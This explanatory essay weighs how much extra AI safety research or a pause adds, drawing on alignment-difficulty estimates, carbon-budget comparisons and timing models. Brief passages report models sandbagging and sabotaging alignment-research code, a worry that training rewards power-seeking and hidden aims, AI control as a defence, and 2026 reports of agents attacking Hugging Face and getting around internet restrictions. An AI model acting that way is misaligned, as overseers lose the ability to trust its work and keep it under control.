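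The forum writer finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns against reasoning from the best guess alone. Suppose the world is on course to spend 40,000 researcher-years on alignment and the best guess is that it needs 50,000. If the difficulty D is log-uniformly distributed between 5,000 and 10 million researcher-years, an extra 10,000 has only about a 3 percent chance of making the difference, even though it would be enough if the best guess were right. finm recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they probably won't make the difference but think the small chance justifies the effort.

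Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make work look less valuable than it is. If the best guess were 500,000, the same extra work would seem useless, though it would still have a 3 percent chance of success on the log-uniform distribution. He added that extra work on such problems often only makes a solution arrive sooner. If 1,000 people work on a problem each year, one more researcher-year makes the solution arrive about nine hours sooner.

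Those nine hours can still be valuable. In a follow-up essay by Cotton-Barratt, the benefit of an extra dollar is roughly

p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the probability of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. For fusion, he guesses a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, yearly spending of $5 billion, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they have so far. An extra dollar then brings about $22 of benefit. The calculation assumes that one funder's dollar neither attracts other people's money nor drives it away, and that a later solution is still a solution. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the second assumption for superintelligence, since they expect nobody to survive a failure.

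### Steam engines and moon landings

Opinions about how hard alignment is cover nearly the whole range from easy to impossible. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, techniques that already existed, such as training a model on human feedback, would be largely enough. In intermediate ones, alignment would take a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In pessimistic ones, nobody could solve alignment, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

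The AI developer Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in intermediate scenarios. This follows from the risk curve, because extra work doesn't lower the risk if people have already done enough or if no amount would be enough. But Anthropic also hoped that in a pessimistic scenario its research would provide evidence that safety techniques don't work, and so help persuade the world to stop. Even research that can't solve alignment might provide the last piece of evidence governments need before they act.

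Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, sketched different views of how hard the problem is as curves over a scale of difficulty. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in computing theory) to "impossible". The curve for Anthropic's view peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near "impossible", according to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a forum post by a writer called Roger.

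Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that his own view is still close to that curve. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but he doesn't take this as much evidence against an Apollo-sized problem, because people can still check what these models do. He worries most about training AIs on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which might reward them for seeking power and hiding their aims. In early 2024, he put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20 to 25 percent, and he says AI developers have hardly begun such training. A commenter on the post disagrees that the hard part is still untested, arguing that today's AIs have already shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation.

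Others have become more optimistic. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even without further progress on alignment.

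Roger's post tries to put researcher-years on Olah's scale. It estimates that safety and alignment work has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle value of about 10,000. Its estimates for comparison are 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. These figures are very rough. Chatbots produced most of them, and two chatbots gave consistently different answers about the size of the safety field.

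Roger thinks alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. If the 10,000 person-years spent so far are 10 to 20 percent of the work, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. If every number in that range is equally likely, an extra person-year has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being decisive if the world's total effort ends up within the range, and no chance if it falls short of 50,000. Roger expects the total to fall short at the current rate and wants the field to grow more than twice as fast.

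The weak point is the estimate of how much of the research is already done. Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all the difficulty of a research problem may lie in one part, so solving the other parts may bring people hardly any closer to a solution. Hubinger thinks alignment is like this, and that the hard part is overseeing systems smarter than people. Roger doubts that everything depends on one breakthrough, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions.

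The post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even if alignment is only that hard, people will probably die unless governments and AI developers take the risk of extinction more seriously.

### A high risk is not a high chance of helping

Critics sometimes call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You hardly believe him, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet seems to have the higher expected value. Defenders often answer that AI safety work can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk of catastrophe isn't tiny.

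This answer uses the probability of a catastrophe, but the value of your contribution depends on how much it lowers that probability. Suppose a town has a 50 percent chance of flooding tonight, and a stranger offers to hold back the river with a spell in exchange for your wallet. You shouldn't pay, even though a flood is quite likely, because the spell almost certainly won't work.

If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 90 percent because success is far out of reach, one more researcher may be able to do little to lower it. A low risk also limits what she can add. If Dalrymple's estimate of 5 to 8 percent is right, all further alignment research together can lower the risk by at most eight percentage points. Over 100,000 researcher-years, that averages at most 1 in 1.25 million per researcher-year. Her effect depends more directly on the slope of the risk curve, or how much the risk falls with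 additional effort. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says in the Transformer article that he thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

Under the log-uniform distribution, with M at 10 million, a researcher who contributes 40 years has about a 1 in 950 chance of making the difference if the world's total would otherwise be 5,000 researcher-years. Her chance is 1 in 9,500 if the total would be 50,000, and 1 in 190,000 if it would be 1 million. All three chances are much higher than the 1 in 6 million that Neyman gave a typical swing-state voter in 2024, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Even one year of work with a 1 in 7.6 million chance of saving 8 billion people would save about 1,000 lives in expectation.

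These figures assume that a catastrophe happens if and only if people do too little research. If AI companies would adopt a solution only a quarter of the time, her chance of preventing one is a quarter as large. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

Some defenders of safety work add that almost anyone is only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. But even a short chain can transmit very little influence. If each of four people in a chain has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the next one's mind, the message gets through 1 time in 100 million. People arguing for faster AI development can also use connections like these.

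### Safety work that makes things worse

Safety research can make an AI catastrophe more likely, whereas pouring a pint of water into Parfit's cart can't make the men in the desert thirstier. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also mentioned a long-running dispute over training on human feedback, which helped make AI models commercially valuable. Some people doubt that developing this method was safety research. Anthropic thinks it was, because later safety methods depend on it.

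Speeding up AI development even slightly can cancel out a lot of safety research. Suppose 1,000 people are working on safety, and a new researcher's discoveries cause somebody to build a superintelligence one day earlier. She adds a year of work, but the others lose 1,000 days of work in total, or about 2.7 years. If all the work is equally useful, she does more harm than good once she brings the date forward by more than about nine hours. The harm may be greater still if research is most useful in the last days, when researchers can study the systems most like the dangerous one.

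An additional researcher's expected effect is the chance that she averts a catastrophe minus the chance that she causes one. If the first is 1 in 38,000 and the second is 1 in 50,000, the difference is about 1 in 158,000. If the second is instead 1 in 30,000, she is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to avert one and should not do the research. Nobody knows both chances precisely enough to be sure which is larger.

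People who work on AI safety also disagree about which projects are harmful, partly because the same project can help in one scenario and do harm in another. Building more powerful models to study them may be fairly safe if alignment is easy and dangers appear gradually, but reckless if alignment is nearly impossible and AIs can hide their aims. Anthropic argued that researchers need access to advanced models because many safety problems and methods appear only in those models, but admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off. Such a project may do expected good on some reasonable estimates and expected harm on others, like Mira's signature when it might provoke a lawsuit.

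This doesn't count against all safety research. A method for catching an AI that cheats on its tests, for example, may do little to help developers make their models more powerful. But a researcher can't assume that her work helps just because it is called safety research. If she is wrong about whether it helps or harms, multiplying its estimated effect by an enormous number of lives makes her error larger.

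### Why a year of research isn't a vote

Unlike voters, whose votes count equally, researchers differ enormously in how much they contribute. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment?* points out that the top people in a field influence its progress disproportionately, and that a year of research achieves more today than it did in the nineteenth century. Suppose a tenth of researchers do nine-tenths of the useful work. Each of the others then contributes only a ninth of the average, so a 1 in 38,000 chance becomes 1 in 342,000. A student who can't tell which group she will be in may still use the average, but someone with a long record probably shouldn't.

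The same inequality makes indirect help more valuable. On these figures, each top researcher does nine times the average amount of work. An assistant who makes one of them 20 percent more productive adds 1.8 average researcher-years, about 16 times as much as a typical researcher adds directly. Someone who persuades a future top researcher to enter the field may add still more.

Contributions that work through other people are also easy to double count. If a recruiter brings in someone who finds a decisive result, the recruiter and the researcher may each have made the whole difference, just as 60 decisive contributors can each have a marginal effect of 100 units. But a funder who adds the recruiter's claim to the researcher's will count the same result twice. If the researcher takes a job that someone nearly as good would have filled, her contribution is the difference between what the two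 would achieve in that job, plus the value of what the other person does instead.

Research can be redundant in a way that votes seldom are, because a second identical proof settles no new question. Nye and colleagues discuss an example from Nefsky in which three people want to buy food for starving hikers from a machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 bill, another a $10 bill and the third a quarter. The bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy another. Similarly, a second team that is certain to repeat the first team's result adds nothing, unless the result needs checking.

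Teams rarely know in advance that they will duplicate each other's work. If each team has an independent 50 percent chance of solving a problem, a second team raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50 to 75 percent, and a third raises it to 87.5 percent. The tenth adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. If all the teams use the same method and would fail for the same reason, even the second may add nothing. A researcher with an unusual approach can therefore add more than a better researcher who uses the same approach as everyone else.

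Some contributions are useless without others. A method for detecting hidden aims in an AI may be useless unless someone also works out how to remove them, and both may be useless unless companies apply them. A count of researcher-years doesn't reflect this dependence. Ten thousand researcher-years on detection may leave the world no safer than a thousand, while a few on the missing part could make all the earlier work useful.

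There may also be no single threshold. Cotton-Barratt's essay on research fields covers the case of many separate problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit. Suppose ten equally important safety problems take 10 researcher-years each, ten take 100 each and ten take 1,000 each. If people solve the easiest ones first, the first 100 researcher-years solve ten problems, the next 1,000 solve ten more and the next 10,000 solve the last ten. The benefit of an extra year is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, as it is with one problem of unknown difficulty, but here the field makes steady and visible progress.

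This is closer to Roger's picture of many layers of precautions, and it makes a researcher's contribution much less of a gamble. However, Cotton-Barratt assumes that no one discovery matters far more than the rest, and that harder problems aren't systematically more important. Hubinger would probably reject both assumptions, since he thinks the hardest part of alignment determines whether it succeeds.

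### When AI does the research

AI systems may soon do much of the safety research. Roger suggests that a data centre full of reliable AIs could contribute millions of person-years of alignment research within a few years. If they added just 1 million person-years, then under the log-uniform distribution, one more human year of ordinary research would have about a 1 in 7.6 million chance of being decisive.

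Human researchers still have reason to start now, because the AIs' work is useful only if people can trust it, and people may need human research to find out whether they can. Suppose one researcher spends a year on better ways to check AI research, and this makes an extra 0.01 percent of the AIs' million researcher-years usable. That year would add as much as 100 years of ordinary work.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives several reasons to keep working on the hard parts now. Automation will probably arrive gradually, so people may still have to do much of the work when they reach the hard parts. They also need to align the AIs that do the research, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. If people haven't worked on these problems themselves, they won't know what to ask of the AIs or how to judge the results. And in a race, companies may not have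 enough time to do everything at the end.

Roger notes in reply to a comment that experiments have already shown misaligned models holding back their abilities and sabotaging code for alignment research. Hubinger therefore wants a second layer of defence, called control, which aims to get useful research out of an AI even if it is misaligned. Without control, the extra researcher-years could do harm. If a million AI researchers endorsed a flawed safety method, a company might switch on a system it would otherwise have left off.

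## Carbon budgets and AI deadlines: when a contribution must arrive

If researchers finish a safety method a month after a company switches on a dangerous AI, the method may come too late to help. But a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in 2040 lowers total emissions over time by as much as a tonne avoided today. This difference affects when people should contribute and how much they gain by delaying the danger.

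### How much carbon dioxide is left

Because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches a given level. They call this amount the remaining carbon budget.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) calculates the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C by first subtracting the 1.24°C of warming that people had caused on average over 2016–2025. It then subtracts 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than carbon dioxide, which leaves 0.16°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, that allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of the decade. People had already emitted 213 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 billion. These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes, and the full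 calculation gives 130 billion.

The table gives their budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes, for different chances of staying below each level.

| Warming limit | 83% chance | 50% chance | 17% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 30 | 130 | 340 |
| 1.7°C | 300 | 500 | 930 |
| 2°C | 690 | 1,050 | 1,800 |

The percentages cover only the uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. How far people cut methane and other pollutants could raise or lower each budget by about 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the central budget for 1.5°C.

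The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) more recently estimates the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Fossil fuel emissions will probably fall slightly in 2026, but fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia are likely to push total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

The estimated budget doesn't always shrink as people emit more. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes for a second year, even though people emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025. It explains that the estimate didn't fall because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected. Estimates of past emissions change too. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that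 the latest are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than the previous ones, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought.

Governments chose the 1.5°C limit, and there is no reason to expect harm to jump sharply at exactly that temperature, even though the word "budget" suggests a threshold. The first tonne over the budget does about as much expected harm as the last tonne within it. This matters because the United Nations declared in September 2026 that the world would miss the target within a few years (Gulf News, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026), and every tonne emitted after that will still add to the warming.

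### When the date of a tonne matters

The timing of emissions hardly affects how warm the planet eventually gets, but the harm also depends on how fast it warms. Forster and colleagues estimate that people are now warming it by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, another half a degree would take about 19 years. Spreading the same emissions over twice as long would give coastal towns, farmers and wild species about 37 years to adapt to the same warming.

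It also matters whether people avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide before warming peaks or remove one afterwards. Forster and colleagues say that if the world exceeded its budget by a small amount and later removed the excess from the air, the temperature would probably return to about the intended level. But some models suggest that removal works less well for a large excess. Even if the temperature did return, an ice sheet that had passed its tipping point in the meantime might keep melting.

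Removal on that scale is also a long way off. The Global Carbon Budget estimates that new removal technologies offset about 2 million tonnes of fossil emissions each year, which is less than half an hour's worth. At that rate, removing the emissions of 2026 would take about 20,000 years. New forests absorb far more, but only about half as much as permanent deforestation emits.

A late start also leaves less time for the remaining cuts. Suppose the world wants to emit no more than another 500 billion tonnes, the central budget for 1.7°C. If emissions start falling in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes a year, people have 23 years to reach zero. If emissions stay level for five years first, they then have only 13. A tonne avoided late counts as much as one avoided early, but cutting emissions that quickly may be much harder.

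Current plans would cut emissions far too slowly to meet the stricter target. dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports a United Nations estimate that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Even if countries carried out all their planned measures, emissions would fall by at most 15 percent.

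### Acting before enough others have joined

Some philosophers hold that a person has to help prevent a collective harm only once she knows that enough others are willing to help. Hindriks (2023), in *When to Start Saving the Planet?*, objects that recruiting enough people takes time, and that this view would require nobody to cut emissions in the meantime. He proposes that she should act once she has a good enough prospect of helping, which may be before enough others have joined.

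This is plausible for carbon dioxide because early contributions last. Suppose that keeping emissions below some threshold requires 100 households to save 10 tonnes each, and only 20 have done so. If the other 80 join ten years later, before emissions reach the threshold, the first 200 tonnes still count. By contrast, if one person pushes a stalled car for a minute without moving it and then gives up, her effort doesn't help people who arrive later. Early carbon savings can still be wasted if the other households never join, so a household deciding whether to save early has to estimate how likely the others are to join.

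### Ord's case for doing some work later

People working on AI safety may have to finish before a deadline, but they shouldn't necessarily do every kind of work as soon as possible. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord discussed when to do each kind.

Ord's main reason for waiting is that we are "nearsighted with respect to time". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then discover that another danger was greater, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought research on a specific risk done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of such research done later.

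But some kinds of work are more valuable early on. The sooner a movement finds out it is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. People who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruitment can also multiply the work that gets done. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting early might well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grew too fast might change its values or collapse. Building up money and political influence depends less on foreseeing what will be needed, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter most.

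Some research also has to happen in stages, just as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next. Extra researchers in the final year can't make up for stages that nobody has started. Ord was least certain about this consideration, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He therefore recommended spending more of the next decade on finding the right direction, building skills and attracting people, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later. He relied partly on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade ended in 2024, so his argument now supports much more research on specific risks than it did when he wrote it.

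### Preparing for an early deadline

Nobody knows when the deadline will be. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this uncertainty is a reason to start direct research early, since only people working now can prepare for a near deadline, while many others will have time to prepare for a distant one.

Suppose researchers have done 5,000 researcher-years of safety work without solving the problem, and they add 2,000 each year. Suppose also that the amount of work required is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range up to 10 million researcher-years. If the deadline is three years away, they will have done 11,000 researcher-years by then, and one extra researcher-year has about a 1 in 84,000 chance of being decisive. If the deadline is 20 years away, they will have done 45,000, and the chance is about 1 in 342,000. A researcher who can prepare for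 only one of these deadlines should therefore choose the early one, unless it is less than about a quarter as likely as the late one.

Cotton-Barratt compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). In his first model, the value of work on AI that comes soon, relative to work on AI that comes later, is the product of three ratios:

(probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon / relevance to later) × (total work if later / total work if soon)

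He asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was much less likely to come soon than later, but their estimates imply that extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable.

The first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. In his second model, work attracts more work, so anyone who increases the total work on a problem by 1 percent keeps it 1 percent higher from then on. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median answer was that they had done three times as much on AI that comes later as on AI that comes soon, which made work on AI that comes soon about two-thirds as valuable (0.22 × 3) as work on AI that comes later.

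The estimates varied so much that the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 when everyone's lowest answers are combined and 153 when the highest are. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the result. He concludes only that both kinds of work are worth doing and that AI that comes soon may be getting too little attention. This may be because people hate looking silly, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for an early deadline that never comes will seem to have wasted that time.

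*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence. An ordinary donor has a harder problem because she also has to guess how much everyone else will spend and when.

### A danger that returns every year

Other dangers have no single deadline. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth in one year as in another. AI could pose a similar risk if companies kept deploying new systems that each had a small chance of taking over.

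Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year. Humanity then has about a 36.6 percent chance of surviving for a century. A safety measure that permanently lowers the yearly risk to 0.9 percent raises that chance to 40.5 percent. If the measure comes ten years late, the chance is still 40.1 percent, so the delay loses about a tenth of the benefit. If there were instead a single deadline, a measure that came ten years after it would achieve nothing.

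| | Carbon dioxide | AI with one deadline | A risk that returns every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contribution comes late | It still lowers the total | It may be useless | It misses the risk of the years already past |
| The danger comes a year late | People avoid one year of harm | Researchers get another year to work | People avoid one risky year, if the risk still ends on the same date |

### What a delay is worth

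As the Sunday drive showed, crossing a climate threshold 11 microseconds sooner does very little harm. Even a year's delay gains little if emissions still cross the threshold. If crossing it would do harm for 300 years, the delay avoids only a 300th of that harm. The delay is worth much more if countries use the year to replace coal plants, but then the benefit comes from the carbon dioxide they never emit.

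Delaying an AI deadline lets everyone in the field do more work. Suppose again that researchers have done 5,000 researcher-years and add 2,000 each year, but that a company is about to switch on a superintelligence. A year's delay would raise the total to 7,000 and the chance of success by

ln(7,000 / 5,000) / ln(10,000,000 / 5,000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

Two weeks' delay would add about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success. These numbers are only illustrative. If failure would kill 8 billion people, a year's delay would save about 350 million lives in expectation. Everyone would also live for at least another year.

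If 2,000 people are doing research, delaying the deadline by about four and a half hours adds as much work as an average researcher does in a year. If 1,000 people spend a year campaigning for a delay, they have to push the deadline back by an expected six months to do as much good as they would by spending the year on research.

### How far away the deadline may be

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level differ by more than a decade. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. To count, the AI has to outperform a top professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general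 AI system in October 2032.

Recent progress makes early dates easier to believe. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if AI can do 16-hour tasks today, then in about two and a half years it would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year. But the trend may not last, and a system could become dangerous before or after it reaches human level in every job.

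The next table shows how much the date matters if researchers keep adding 2,000 researcher-years a year from the end of 2026.

| Deadline | Researcher-years by then | Chance that this is enough | A year's delay adds | Two weeks' delay adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 9,000 | 8% | 2.6 points | 0.11 points |
| End of 2032 | 17,000 | 16% | 1.5 points | 0.06 points |
| End of 2050 | 53,000 | 31% | 0.5 points | 0.02 points |

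A year's delay is worth about five times as much if the deadline is in 2028 as if it is in 2050, because the same extra work adds proportionally more to a smaller total. Forecasts that AI will arrive sooner also change Cotton-Barratt's results. If AI were as likely to arrive during his "soon" period, which runs to 2035, as later, both his models would favour work on AI that comes soon, by factors of 15 and 3.

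The table assumes that the field stays the same size. If AIs could do a million researcher-years of trustworthy safety work in a year, delaying a 2028 deadline by one year would add about 62 percentage points. The best time for a delay would therefore be after AIs can do such research but before they can take over, if such a period exists.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and stop them from using tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release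 of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

The value of a two-week pause depends on whether it moves the deadline for everyone. Suppose three companies would build a dangerous AI in January, March and June. If the first pauses for a year, the deadline moves only to March, and if only the second pauses, it doesn't move at all. One company's pause, like one person's contribution, can therefore make little or no difference on its own, so Amodei's second and third steps matter more for delay than the first.

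Coordination will be difficult. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

### What a delay may cost

A pause can make things worse if a less careful company takes the lead. Suppose the leading company has a 20 percent chance of making its AI safe and its closest rival has a 15 percent chance. If the leader pauses and the rival overtakes it, the pause helps only if the extra time adds more than 5 percentage points to the rival's chance. That is more than a full year adds in any of the examples with 2,000 researchers.

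Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. If AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a year's delay would mean a million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is far fewer than the 350 million lives the delay saves in expectation in the example, which assumes that an unsolved safety problem always leads to human extinction. If it did so only 1 time in 350, the delay would save about as many lives in expectation as it lost. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely therefore have a reasonable objection to a long pause, even if they accept every other number.

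The extra time may also be less useful than the calculation assumes. Ord's point about nearsightedness applies to capability as well as dates, because researchers who can study only today's models may not know what work more advanced ones will require. A year of studying weak models could teach them less than a month of studying the kind of system they are worried about. A pause that stops a company's best models from using tools may also stop those models from helping with safety research.

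Progress might also speed up after a pause. Suppose a dangerous system is two years away. If companies kept buying chips during a one-year pause and then advanced twice as fast for a year, they would still reach it on the original date. Researchers would have an extra year with the old models but half as much time with each new one. To avoid this, governments could limit chips as well as training. Companies could also delay the pause until their models were closer to being dangerous, but they would then have to recognise the last safe moment before it passed.
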